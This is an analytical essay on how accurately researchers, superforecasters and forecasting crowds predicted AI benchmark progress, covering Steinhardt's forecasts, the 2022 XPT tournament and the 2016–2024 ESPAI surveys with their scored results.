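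The superforecasters' first answers on MATH, from around July 2022, had been much lower. Their 95th percentile for 2024 was 55%, less than five points above what Minerva had already scored. They had apparently not heard of Minerva, or had run out of time to account for it. The experts may have done better on this question just because they followed the news in their field. By the final round, around October, at least one participant was citing Steinhardt's blog as a warning not to underestimate progress, so the XPT forecasts were not independent of Steinhardt's forecasts.

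The check was a reasonable stopgap, but it favoured anyone who agreed with Metaculus. If the Metaculus crowd was too optimistic about 2024, the check would count against a group that correctly expected less progress. Steinhardt had moved his 2023 forecast for MATH towards the Metaculus median, so it is not surprising that Metaculus users found his views plausible a year later.

The researcher ranked Metaculus and himself roughly equal first, followed by the XPT's AI experts, the XPT's superforecasters and Hypermind, but he did so by judgment, without calculating scores. He also used different evidence for different groups, comparing Hypermind's forecasts with actual results for 2023 and the XPT groups' forecasts with another crowd's expectations for 2024. Hypermind came last because of one benchmark, MMLU.

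### Steinhardt's change of mind about experts

The ranking reversed Steinhardt's impression from the year before that experts underestimated progress even more than forecasters did. He suggested that experts who choose to register forecasts may be more accurate than those who don't, and that the XPT experts may have made more effort. They gave numerical predictions with a small reward for accuracy, while his earlier impression came from informal conversations. He concluded that formal expert forecasts deserve more trust than informal remarks, and that experts can forecast well with some training and the right incentives.

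This is plausible, but Steinhardt's own success adds little support. He made only two forecasts, a limitation he acknowledged. If the questions were independent, an overconfident forecaster whose 80% ranges contain the result only half the time would still get both results inside the ranges one time in four. The chance would be higher for MATH and MMLU, where scores tend to rise together. Steinhardt's 80% range for MATH was also 35 points wide, which was sensible but not hard to hit.

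Steinhardt is also not representative of the median researcher. He had commissioned a forecasting contest, studied why its forecasts failed and practised calibration, and he had a research group to help him. The XPT's experts were unusual too, because they had volunteered for months of forecasting. A typical researcher who did none of this might still make the same mistakes as the people in the hallways.

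The forecasters of 2022 had another advantage over those of 2021: they had just seen a score jump from 6.9% to 50.3%. Steinhardt listed his past underestimates as a reason to raise his forecast. Some of the improvement between the two years may therefore have come from seeing that jump, rather than from formal methods or rewards. Seeing it was not enough by itself, though, because Hypermind's forecasters had also seen it and still expected far too little progress on MMLU.

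The second year weakens Steinhardt's original claim less than his reversal suggests. The claim was about what the median researcher expected in 2021, and nobody collected new evidence about that. The results from 2022 and 2023 suggest that some researchers can forecast benchmarks well when they seriously try, which is compatible with the original claim.

Later summaries have treated the episode as evidence about researchers in general. The 2023 essay on Planned Obsolescence concluded that machine-learning researchers seemed to be getting better at predicting progress on these benchmarks, citing only Steinhardt's forecasts and his favourable view of the XPT experts.

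Sarma and colleagues, writing for the research organisation RAND in April 2026, stated more firmly that by the second year "machine learning researchers had improved their calibration", citing only Steinhardt's post. But nobody had measured researchers' calibration in the first year, so there was nothing to compare the second year with. Sarma and colleagues also wrote that in Steinhardt's experiment the true results had fallen in the far upper tail of both AI experts' and superforecasters' distributions. Steinhardt had said this only of the forecasters he commissioned through Hypermind. The experts he had talked to that year had given him no distributions.

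## The 2022 tournament of superforecasters and experts

The XPT asked about 2024 and 2030, so in 2023 Steinhardt could only compare its forecasts with another crowd's expectations. By mid-2025 the questions about 2024 had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute could score the forecasts against what had happened. This comparison is fairer than any Steinhardt could make, because the tournament's AI experts and superforecasters had answered the same questions in the same months and under the same rules.

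AI was only one of the tournament's subjects. Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run it, described its origins in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The philosopher Toby Ord had published a book with his own estimates of the chance that nuclear war, pandemics, AI and other dangers would ruin humanity's future. Karger and Philip Tetlock looked for a systematic survey of many experts and accurate forecasters on these risks and found none. They also wanted to know whether people who forecast the next few years well hold different views about the next century.

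### How the tournament worked

The tournament ran from June to 31 October 2022 and had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. (Some summaries give these two figures the other way round, including Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*.)

The tournament had 59 questions. Many covered several dates, which is probably why the institute later counted 172. Everyone had to estimate the chance that AI, nuclear war and other dangers would kill a large part of humanity by 2030, 2050 and 2100. The organisers also gave each person a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, including those on AI benchmarks. Participants could answer more, and a few answered all of them.

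Participants first made forecasts without seeing anyone else's. They then joined teams made up of either superforecasters or experts from every field, and revised their forecasts after discussion. In the third stage, the organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team and asked them to debate and revise again. Finally, each team looked at other teams' forecasts and could change its own one last time. Participants explained their reasoning at every stage, and wrote more than five million words in total.

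For questions that would resolve soon, the organisers set money aside and promised bonuses in 2024 and 2030 under a proper scoring rule. Few people will think harder today for a small payment in 78 years, so for questions about 2100 the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which pays people for correctly predicting another group's answers. Participants gave their own forecast and then predicted the answers of the superforecasters and of the other experts.

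Karger's team had tested this method on 1,500 members of the public, split into three groups of 500, who answered questions that would soon resolve. One group had no reward for accuracy, another earned money for being close to the truth, and the third earned money for being close to the forecasts of a superforecaster panel. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the unpaid group. The result is also a reason not to expect too much accuracy from surveys such as ESPAI, which don't reward it.

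The tournament took far more work than a survey. Respondents typically spent dozens of hours on it, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). One participant recalled spending 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics, then waiting over a week for teammates' comments and forgetting the details in the meantime.

Readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Most superforecasters already took part in forecasting tournaments as a hobby, but four months of debating with strangers was an unusual commitment for an expert with a full-time job. The experts who finished were therefore unusually persistent.

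### Who the experts were

The organisers invited people in universities, companies and think tanks who had worked on AI, biological risks, nuclear weapons or climate change, and asked their own contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied. Two analysts sorted the applicants by publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. The organisers wanted more experts on AI than on climate change because they had more questions about AI.

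Hadshar reports that 23 AI experts answered a survey after the tournament, so at least 23 of the 80 experts specialised in AI. The survey was answered by 59 experts, about three quarters of the total. If the AI experts replied at the same rate as the others, there were roughly 30 of them.

Far fewer answered any particular question. For example, only nine AI experts predicted when an advanced AI system would arrive, compared with more than thirty superforecasters. In groups that small, a few different volunteers could change the result a lot. Five AI experts estimated the chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, and their median was 25%. When 23 AI experts answered the same question in the survey afterwards, the median was 5%. The survey had no reward for accuracy and no teamwork, so the numbers might have differed anyway, but a fivefold drop suggests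 that the original five were not typical even of the tournament's own AI experts.

The tournament's experts were not typical of machine-learning researchers either. Karger called them "a convenience sample", meaning people who were available and willing, and said the organisers did not claim that they represented experts in general. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good, and many of its members regard advanced AI as a leading danger and follow its progress closely.

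Some participants doubted that the experts knew much about machine learning. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, wrote in an account quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that he "didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning" and felt as well informed about AI risk as any expert in the discussions. Another participant, who was less worried about AI, commented on Astral Codex Ten that most of the worried people had only a surface-level understanding of the technology.

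Neither commenter had a full view of the tournament. The teams worked separately, so McCluskey met only a small fraction of the participants, and the other comment was about everyone who was worried about AI, including superforecasters. But their complaints are more credible because the two disagreed about how dangerous AI is. The complaints also fit how the organisers recruited. In *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, they asked for people who had studied existential risks, not for people who had trained models.

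In the same invitation, the organisers promised a training module that had improved forecasting accuracy in a randomised trial. The XPT's AI experts had training, teammates, a reward for accuracy and months to think. A typical researcher answering a survey has none of these. The experts had also chosen to spend those months on the dangers of advanced AI, and people who take them seriously probably expect faster progress than their colleagues. If so, the median machine-learning researcher would have given lower forecasts for 2024 than these experts did.

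### What they expected of AI

AI progressed faster than either group expected, and the superforecasters underestimated it by more than the experts did. The probabilities below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament*. QuALITY is a multiple-choice reading comprehension test based on long passages. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics competition for school students.

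| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25.0% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average probability | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

The probabilities in the table come from the several percentiles that participants gave for each benchmark. They are the chances those percentiles imply of a score at least as high as the one AI systems achieved. For example, if a participant's 75th percentile for MATH was 80% and the 95th percentile was 90%, the participant gave a 25% chance to scores above 80% and a 5% chance to scores above 90%. If the actual score was 85%, halfway between, the probability of a score at least that high was about 15%.

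The Olympiad question worked the same way but with dates. Participants gave percentiles for the year in which an AI system would first win gold, and the table shows the probability this implied for a win by July 2025. For example, a forecaster whose 5th percentile was in mid-2025 gave a win by then about a 5% chance.

Well-calibrated forecasters see results above their median about as often as below it, so over many questions the probabilities in the table should average about 50%. A higher number isn't always better, because someone certain of a perfect score on MATH would have given 100% to "at least as high as the actual score" and still made a bad forecast. The experts averaged about 25% and the superforecasters about 10%. The experts were close to 50% on QuALITY, but the Olympiad result badly surprised both groups.

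A question about the cost of training AI systems had a similar result. The superforecasters' median forecast for the most expensive training run by 2024 was $35 million, and the experts' was $60 million, according to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*. Astral Codex Ten cites a leak that put the cost of training GPT-4 at $63 million. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so if the leak was accurate, the cost of a training run had exceeded both medians more than a year early.

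The two groups disagreed much less about 2030. The full report on the tournament, quoted by Astral Codex Ten, found "little or no separation" between their forecasts of MATH, MMLU and QuALITY scores for that year. The superforecasters mostly expected the same high scores to arrive later than the experts did, a natural mistake for someone who knew less about what the newest systems could already do.

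### How much the four results prove

The ratios in the table show how much better the experts' forecasts fit each outcome. The experts considered the MATH result 2.3 times as likely as the superforecasters did. If the four outcomes were independent, one could multiply the ratios to combine them:

(21.4 / 9.3) × (25.0 / 7.2) × (43.5 / 20.1) × (8.6 / 2.3) ≈ 65

Someone who had started out trusting the two groups equally on AI would now favour the experts by 65 to 1. But the assumption behind that ratio also implies that the experts gave all four outcomes together a chance of about 1 in 500, and the superforecasters about 1 in 32,000. The outcomes would then have been very unlikely even by the experts' forecasts, which is a reason to doubt the ratio.

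The outcomes were correlated, because a better general-purpose language model tends to raise scores on several tests at once, as GPT-4 did on MATH and MMLU in 2023. Anyone who underestimated the general pace of progress in 2022 was therefore likely to forecast too low on all four questions.

At the opposite extreme, if the four outcomes could only happen together, the chance of all four would equal the chance of the least likely one, which was 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters. The combined ratio would then be 3.7 to 1. The right figure is probably between 3.7 and 65, but nobody asked the participants how closely they thought the outcomes were linked, so it can't be calculated.

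The calculation also exaggerates the experts' advantage by setting each threshold at the actual result. If the organisers had asked in 2022 whether the best MATH score would pass 60% by 2024, both groups might have thought it likely, and the answer would hardly have distinguished them. The gap between two forecasts looks largest near the limit of what either group thought possible, which is where the actual scores fell. Still, the experts gave the higher probability on every question, and the training-cost results also favoured them. The results are good evidence that these experts understood the pace of AI progress better than these superforecasters, though the evidence is much weaker than 65 to 1.

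### The superforecasters' first answers on MATH

The superforecasters' first forecasts for MATH were considerably worse than the ones in the table. Many of the superforecasters had apparently not noticed Minerva when they made them. At first they gave a 5% chance to a score above 55% in 2024. By the end of the tournament, they gave a 9.3% chance to a score at least as high as the actual one, which was far above 55%.

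The participants' central guess was low because they hadn't heard of Minerva, but they should still have given a wider range. A single paper, already published or about to be, accounted for nearly all the progress they had allowed for over two years. The Hypermind contestants had also given too narrow a range in 2021.

In McCluskey's account, many of the superforecasters suspected that the latest advances were the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment before, which may explain why they expected so little progress. People had been overestimating AI for about 75 years, so forecasters who relied on the historical record had good reason to discount exciting news. Superforecasters do well on geopolitical questions partly by asking how often similar things have happened in the past. This method works badly when a field speeds up, because the past contains few similar cases.

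The AI experts did not start with such low forecasts on MATH, and the later stages gave them a chance to tell the superforecasters what they knew. The institute can't measure how much the superforecasters learned from the experts and how much they found out on their own. Karger said too few people answered the shorter-run questions at both the beginning and the end, and called this a flaw in the project. The institute therefore reported only final forecasts.

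By October the superforecasters had spent weeks in the same teams as experts, reading their explanations, so the table compares two groups that could consult each other. If the groups had worked separately throughout, the superforecasters would probably have done worse on MATH, and the experts' advantage would have been larger.

### Accuracy on all 38 questions

The experts' advantage disappears when questions on subjects other than AI are included. By mid-2025, 38 questions had resolved, on subjects including AI, nuclear weapons, bioweapons and clean energy. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which is about the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles on a bell curve. This gap was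 small enough to be due to chance.

The experts' forecasts about climate technology were less accurate than the superforecasters'. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had predicted 320,000 tonnes and the experts 600,000.

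The experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and clean energy. They were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI, where progress was fast, and less accurate on clean energy, where it was slow. People who devote their careers to a technology may tend to expect a lot from it. If that is the whole explanation, the AI experts did well because their field happened to advance quickly, and they would have been less accurate than the superforecasters if progress had stalled.

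A general bias probably isn't the whole explanation, since the first answers on MATH suggest that the AI experts also had better information. Two climate questions are too few to establish a general habit, and the climate experts were different people from the AI experts. But the possibility matters for the claim about machine-learning researchers, because a group whose usual bias happens to match events can be more accurate than another for several years without being any better at noticing when the trend changes.

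The institute compared the participants' forecasts with those of two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and another that continued the current trend. After hours of research and debate, the typical superforecaster and the typical expert were no more accurate than either algorithm.

This result is weaker evidence against the forecasters than it seems, because many of the questions suited the algorithms. Some were about rare events that did not happen, such as attacks with unconventional weapons. An algorithm that predicts no change is almost certain to be right about those, while a careful forecaster who gives an attack a 3% chance loses a little accuracy each time no attack happens. Other questions were about quantities that change slowly from year to year.

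Benchmarks are a harder test for such algorithms. A forecast of no change, made at the end of the tournament, would have left the best MATH score at Minerva's 50.3%, which was much too low. Forecasts that extended the trend depended on when they were made. The line that Steinhardt drew through Minerva's score reaches 100% before the end of 2023, but the same method would have given a flat line the day before Google's announcement. Choosing which line to draw requires the judgement that the algorithm was supposed to replace.

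Median forecasts were much more accurate than individual ones. Taking the median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups, so asking many people was more useful than choosing between experts and superforecasters. There was weak evidence that the medians beat a forecast of no change, but they did not beat one that extended the past trend.

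Experts and superforecasters nearly tied, but both groups forecast far better than the public, so knowledge and practice still helped. The institute also put questions to educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. A participant with that score would have been at about the 3rd percentile.

### Short-run accuracy and views of the next century

The AI experts were much more worried than the superforecasters about AI in the long run. The experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, while the superforecasters' was 0.38%. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period at 12%, and the superforecasters put it at about 2%. The experts expected an advanced AI system, as the tournament defined it, by 2046, and the superforecasters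 expected one by 2060.

The institute divided participants into four groups according to their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and beliefs about long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The AI experts did better on benchmarks, but these results don't suggest that they are also more likely to be right about extinction.

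This result is weak evidence of who understood AI best, because the accuracy score covers 38 questions, most of them not about AI. A participant who badly underestimated progress on the MATH benchmark could still earn a good score by correctly predicting that nobody would use a nuclear weapon. A score based only on AI questions would be more relevant, but it would depend on a few outcomes that tend to occur together.

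The participants who were most and least concerned about AI gave similar answers to the 45 shorter-run questions, so even perfect information about the next few years could not have done much to show which group was right about the next century. In a later project, Karger's team worked with 22 people, some of whom gave AI a 25% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 and some of whom gave it 0.1%. The team looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would bring the two sides together. On average, learning the answer to the best question they found would narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

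Before any questions had resolved, the organisers reported that the participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. The Forecasting Research Institute was testing whether this skill could be an early sign of whose long-range forecasts to trust, so the finding seemed to favour the sceptics. Accuracy on the questions that have since resolved has not been linked to lower risk estimates. Predicting other people's forecasts may be a different skill from predicting events, particularly when most forecasters are wrong in the same direction, as they were about AI.

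More of the tournament's questions will be settled in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have stated by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI experts 9%, though only five AI experts answered.

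## The 2016 survey of researchers, scored against what happened

The first ESPAI survey, from May and June 2016, is the closest thing to a record of the median machine-learning researcher's forecasts. Steinhardt had only an impression of what his colleagues expected, and the XPT's experts had volunteered for months of forecasting. For the survey, AI Impacts and its academic collaborators wrote to 1,634 people who had published the year before at NIPS or ICML, two of the field's leading conferences, and 352 replied. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that respondents had about 2,700 citations on average, compared with 4,500 for those who didn't reply, and had spent fewer years in the field. They were somewhat junior, but they weren't chosen for an interest in forecasting.

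The survey is best known for its forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive, but the organisers also asked about 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a school essay. Many of those forecasts can now be checked. Each respondent was given four tasks at random. Some estimated how many years it would take for each task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, while the others estimated the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) defines a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year, whether or not any lab would choose to.

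Respondents gave different answers to the two forms of the question, although both ask for the same beliefs. Katja Grace (2017), who led the survey, reported that the median respondent thought either 28 or 16 of the 32 tasks likely within ten years, depending on the form. These were quick guesses. In AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, the organisers estimated 12 minutes for the whole survey and asked for "current best guesses". Between 24 and 52 people considered each task, split between the two forms, so each median comes from roughly 12 to 26 answers.

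The table gives the median forecasts for nine of the tasks, in years after the survey, from the respondents who answered in years. The last column gives the judgement of Patrick Levermore, who scored the forecasts in February 2023.

| Task | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance | Met by February 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 1 | 3 | 5.5 | Yes |
| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 2 | 4 | 6 | No |
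| Beat the best players at StarCraft 2 | 2 | 5 | 10 | No |
| Fold laundry as well as a shop worker | 2 | 5.5 | 10 | No |
| Write a history essay that gets high grades at school | 2 | 7 | 15 | No |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 3 | 10 | 20 | Yes |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 5 | 10 | 15 | Yes |
| Explain a machine's moves in a computer game | 5 | 10 | 15 | Yes |
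| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 15 | 35 | 55 | No |

### Nine tasks expected, ten met

In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, Levermore (2023) compared the probabilities that the researchers gave for 5.5 years after the survey with what labs had publicly achieved after 6.5 years. He allowed the extra year because a lab may take that long to carry out a feasible task. He judged that labs had achieved 10 of the 32 tasks, and was 90% sure that the right number was between 7 and 15. Levermore worked at the research organisation Rethink Priorities and posted his results on the Effective Altruism Forum.

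To find how many the researchers had expected, he grouped the tasks by their rough probability at 5.5 years and added up:

4 × 5% + 14 × 15% + 6 × 30% + 5 × 55% + 2 × 80% + 1 × 90% ≈ 9

The total was therefore almost exactly right. Levermore used a cruder method for the Brier score. For example, the researchers gave the Python task a 10% chance of being feasible after 3 years and a 50% chance after 10. Their probability for 5.5 years must lie between the two, but Levermore rounded it down to 10%. Labs achieved the task, so the squared gap is (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81. A straight line between the two points gives 24% at 5.5 years and a squared gap of 0.57.

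After rounding, 24 tasks had a probability of 10%, seven had 50% and one, poker, had 90%. Labs had met six of the 10% tasks, and poker. A 50% forecast costs 0.25 whatever happens, so the score is

(6 × 0.81 + 18 × 0.01 + 7 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.01) / 32 = 0.21

This is better than the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering 50% to everything, though not by much.

Levermore thought the rounding penalised the researchers unfairly. It did on Python, but it helped them on tasks that labs had not met. A straight line gives the school essay 38%, for a penalty of 0.14 instead of 0.01, and gives Angry Birds 80%, for a penalty of 0.64 instead of 0.25. With straight lines for all 32 tasks, the overall score is 0.22, so the gains and losses nearly cancel.

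The people who gave probabilities for fixed years did about as well. Levermore left them out because their earliest forecasts were for 2026, but one of his readers suggested converting the forecasts by assuming the same chance of success every year. A 50% chance within ten years then becomes 32% within 5.5. On that assumption, they expected about eight tasks to be achieved by then, and their forecasts score 0.20 using Levermore's verdicts.

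### Testing the pace and the order

A Brier score means little without another to compare it with, and there was none, so Levermore created some by altering the researchers' own forecasts. They would have scored 0.26 if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every task sooner by that factor. Even a factor of 1.2 made the score worse in both directions, at 0.25 for later and 0.24 for sooner. He concluded that the researchers had judged the general pace of progress fairly well.

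The rounding exaggerates these differences, however. With straight lines, the scores are 0.22 for the actual forecasts, 0.23 for the later ones and 0.25 for the sooner ones. The actual forecasts still score best, but people who expected everything to take 50% longer would have done almost as well.

Levermore also tested whether the researchers knew which tasks would come first. He shuffled the forecasts among the tasks at random, so that translation might get the dates for laundry, and got a score of 0.31. He took this as slight evidence that the researchers knew which areas would advance fastest. But he shuffled only once, and 0.31 is worse than the average over all possible shuffles, which is about 0.27. About one shuffle in nine scores at least as well as the researchers did.

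Someone who knew only that labs would achieve 10 of the 32 tasks could have given each task a 31% chance and also scored 0.21. The researchers did not know the total in advance, so getting it right was an achievement. But their predictions of which tasks would come sooner added very little to their accuracy.

### Language came early, games and robots late

The researchers predicted the total correctly partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. They gave eight tasks at least a 50% chance of being achieved within 5.5 years, and labs achieved four of them. The other four were folding laundry and three game tasks: Angry Birds, StarCraft, and beating novices at Atari games after 20 minutes of training.

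Labs also completed six tasks that the researchers had given less than a 50% chance. Four involved writing text or code: the Python task, explaining a machine's moves, and answering two kinds of difficult question. The other two were transcribing speech and constructing a new view of a scene from a video.

Researchers in 2016 therefore underestimated language models, the kind of mistake Steinhardt later attributed to his colleagues, but they overestimated robots and game-playing systems. A survey that asked only about language would have shown them to be too pessimistic, as the Hypermind forecasters were about MATH and MMLU.

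The 2023 scoring also came too early to test the most distant dates. The researchers gave AI an even chance of matching the best Putnam entrants by 2051. No system had done so by February 2023, so they got a nearly perfect score on that task. AI's gold-medal result at the Olympiad in 2025 makes their date look decades too late.

### Disputed verdicts

Several of Levermore's verdicts are debatable. Reversing one changes the score by 0.025 if the researchers' rounded probability was 10% or 90%, and has no effect if it was 50%.

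| Task | Probability used | Levermore's verdict | Score with the opposite verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft 2 | 50% | Not met | 0.21 |
| Sorting long lists | 50% | Met | 0.21 |
| Python code | 10% | Met | 0.19 |
| Transcribing speech | 10% | Met | 0.19 |
| School history essay | 10% | Not met | 0.24 |
| Translation | 10% | Not met | 0.24 |
| All Atari games | 10% | Not met | 0.24 |
| World Series of Poker | 90% | Met | 0.24 |

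The StarCraft task was to beat the best human players at least half the time. DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked in the top 0.15% of players on the game's European server, according to *Forecasting AI Progress*, but did not beat the very best. Levermore first counted the task as achieved, then changed his mind when a reader objected. Another reader replied that DeepMind had deliberately limited how fast AlphaStar could act, and that a lab could probably win by removing the limit.

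Levermore revised a second verdict at the same time. He had doubted that AI could explain a machine's moves in any game, until a reader described ChatGPT explaining its moves in chess and he tried it himself with Scrabble. The two changes raised the score from 0.19 to 0.21. All of the increase came from the verdict on explaining moves, because the researchers had given StarCraft 50%, and a 50% forecast scores the same whether or not the event happens.

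Levermore and Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts disagreed about how a system had to do the survey's sorting task. The task required a system that learns to sort lists much longer than any it trained on, without being given the form of the solution. Levermore cited an algorithm that sorts up to a billion numbers faster than standard methods. Stein-Perlman objected that the question required a particular kind of neural network, but later deferred to Levermore on this task.

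He had a similar objection to the Python verdict. The survey described a system "given only" a definition of a sorted list and some examples of sorting, but OpenAI's Codex had trained on public code that included sorting programs. Levermore took "given" to mean what a user supplies after training. If Levermore was wrong, the milestone had not been met, and the researchers' score improves because they had assigned it a low probability.

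The longest argument was about the school essay, which had to earn high grades and get past plagiarism detectors. Levermore knew of a teacher who had given two ChatGPT history essays 9 out of 20 or lower. A reader replied that Antony Aumann, a philosophy professor, had found that ChatGPT wrote the best paper in his class. Levermore suspected that the student had written some of it.

Another reader reported in the comments on Levermore's revised post that they had asked ChatGPT for an essay on whaling and the industrial revolution, the survey's example, and sent it to a history teacher. She gave it 5 out of 9, a strong pass but not a high grade, and said it lacked critical analysis and historical detail. Levermore still counted the essay milestone as unmet, although he thought GPT-4, which OpenAI released a few weeks later, would meet the standard. Counting the milestone as met raises the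 researchers' score to 0.24, barely better than answering 50% to everything.

Grace had judged the Atari task differently from Levermore. In 2020 DeepMind announced that its system Agent57 had beaten a human standard on 57 Atari games. The survey task covered "all Atari games", of which there are hundreds. In *Atari early*, Grace argued that most of the 57 seemed to be a fair sample, so a leading lab could probably master the rest within a year. She concluded that the task was more likely than not feasible, about six years before the date by which the researchers had given it even odds.

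Levermore counted the poker milestone as met, but some of her readers had doubts. Although the 2019 program Pluribus beat top professionals, winning the World Series of Poker means beating tables of nine or ten people, including weak players whose mistakes such programs did not exploit. The tournament also involves so much luck that a mediocre player sometimes wins.

Levermore's range for the number of tasks met is 7 to 15. If all the mistaken verdicts were about tasks given a 10% probability, the score could be anywhere from about 0.14 to 0.34, so the figure of 0.21 is much less certain than the comparisons with shifted forecasts make it look.

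### Why "feasible" is hard to settle

A task may have been feasible even if no AI has publicly achieved it. The clearest case is the video game Angry Birds. The researchers gave AI a 90% chance of succeeding at it within six years, and that hadn't happened. But academic teams with modest computing power have won most years of the game's annual AI competition, and no large lab seems to have made a serious attempt. The competition's organisers suspect that current methods don't suit the game. It is unclear whether a well-funded lab would have succeeded.

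Levermore counted only public successes, so he probably undercounted. He guessed, with little confidence, that if the top labs had tried a year earlier, they would have had a 40% to 50% chance of managing two of a group of four tasks that included Angry Birds and laundry. If he was right, labs could have done 12 or more of the survey's tasks when the researchers expected 9, and the researchers had been too pessimistic overall.

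*Forecasting AI Progress* avoided the problem in its 2019 survey by asking when someone would achieve each task and make the result public. The paper also checked the 2016 forecasts. By its count, the researchers had expected labs to meet 3.92 milestones by January 2022, and labs had met two, Atari and poker. This makes the researchers look slightly too optimistic, although the gap is small enough to be chance. The paper noted that some language tasks might already be feasible but did not count them, because nobody was known to have run the newest models on them. Levermore scored the forecasts 13 months later, when ChatGPT was available.

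The team also combined the answers differently and put the researchers' even-odds date for Atari at late 2033. The median among people who answered in years is 2026. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* averaged everyone's probabilities and gives about 2025. The score for "the researchers' forecast" therefore depends on which of these dates is used.

### Skill or round numbers

In June 2023, the writer Scott Alexander graded the same 32 tasks in *Through a Glass Darkly*, an essay for the magazine *Asterisk*, and at first called the researchers' accuracy "mind-boggling". By his count, they had expected six tasks too early and six too late, which he summed up as "just right". His table appears to show eight that came later than expected, but three were late by a year or less. Only Angry Birds fell outside the researchers' 90% range. He counted the school essay as met in 2023, the year they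 had predicted.

Alexander then looked at the 2022 round of the survey, in which researchers did far worse on the same tasks, and began to doubt that the first round had shown much skill. He suggested that people with no clear view pick a number of years that sounds suitable, such as about three for an easy task, five to ten for a harder one and fifty for a very hard one. Such guesses could turn out to be right by chance.

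The 2016 medians fit this explanation well. For 15 of the 32 tasks, the 50% date was exactly ten years away. Thirteen of those 15 also had a 10% date exactly five years away and a 90% date 15 or 20 years away. These 13 include reading aloud like an actor, assembling any LEGO set, writing a hit song and outrunning the fastest humans over five kilometres. Researchers who had studied each problem would be unlikely to find them all equally far off. Answering in round numbers would also explain why the researchers got the total about right and the order mostly wrong.

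No group of forecasters answered these questions in 2016, so the survey can't show whether superforecasters or an open crowd would have done better than the researchers. Levermore wanted political pundits, technical experts and professional forecasters to answer the same questions in future. He also suggested asking what labs will have done, rather than what they could do.

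## The 2022, 2023 and 2024 surveys and the milestones they missed

AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in the summer of 2022, in October 2023 and in December 2024. The 2022 answers show what researchers expected a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and language models became famous, and the later answers show how far they changed their minds.

In 2022 the organisers wrote to authors from two conferences, NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) and ICML. They added four more venues in 2023, and the number of responses nearly quadrupled. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the wider pool had no notable effect on opinion. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes almost all the questions as identical to those of 2016 and 2022.

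The 2023 list had 39 tasks, 32 from 2016 with small edits and seven new ones. The organisers kept every old task, even if they thought AI had already managed it. Each respondent again considered four tasks, but because there were so many more respondents, each task received about 250 answers, compared with 24 to 52 in 2016.

To get a single date for each task, the team fitted a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to each person's three answers. The curve gives that person's probability for every future year. The team then averaged everyone's probabilities and took the year in which the average reaches 50% as the forecast date.

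This date can differ from the middle respondent's. Suppose three researchers each think that a task has the same chance of being solved every year, and they give it a 50% chance of being solved within 5, 30 and 100 years respectively. After 22 years, their probabilities are about 95%, 40% and 14%, which average 50%. The combined forecast is therefore 22 years, although the middle researcher said 30. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the curve-fitting and the averaging involve judgement, so a difference of a few years between two rounds may not mean much.

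### Tasks that AI could already do

Every fitted curve starts on the day of the survey, so the combined date would have come out slightly in the future even if all the respondents had known that AI could already do a task. This makes the forecasts for several of the old tasks hard to interpret.

Patrick Levermore, who scored the 2016 forecasts, judged that labs had met 10 of the 32 tasks by February 2023, eight months before the 2023 survey. Those 10 included writing Python code for simple algorithms and answering open-ended factual questions better than an expert. The 2016 respondents had expected both in 2026. The 2023 respondents gave both tasks an even chance of being met within the next ten years, but if Levermore was right, labs had already met them.

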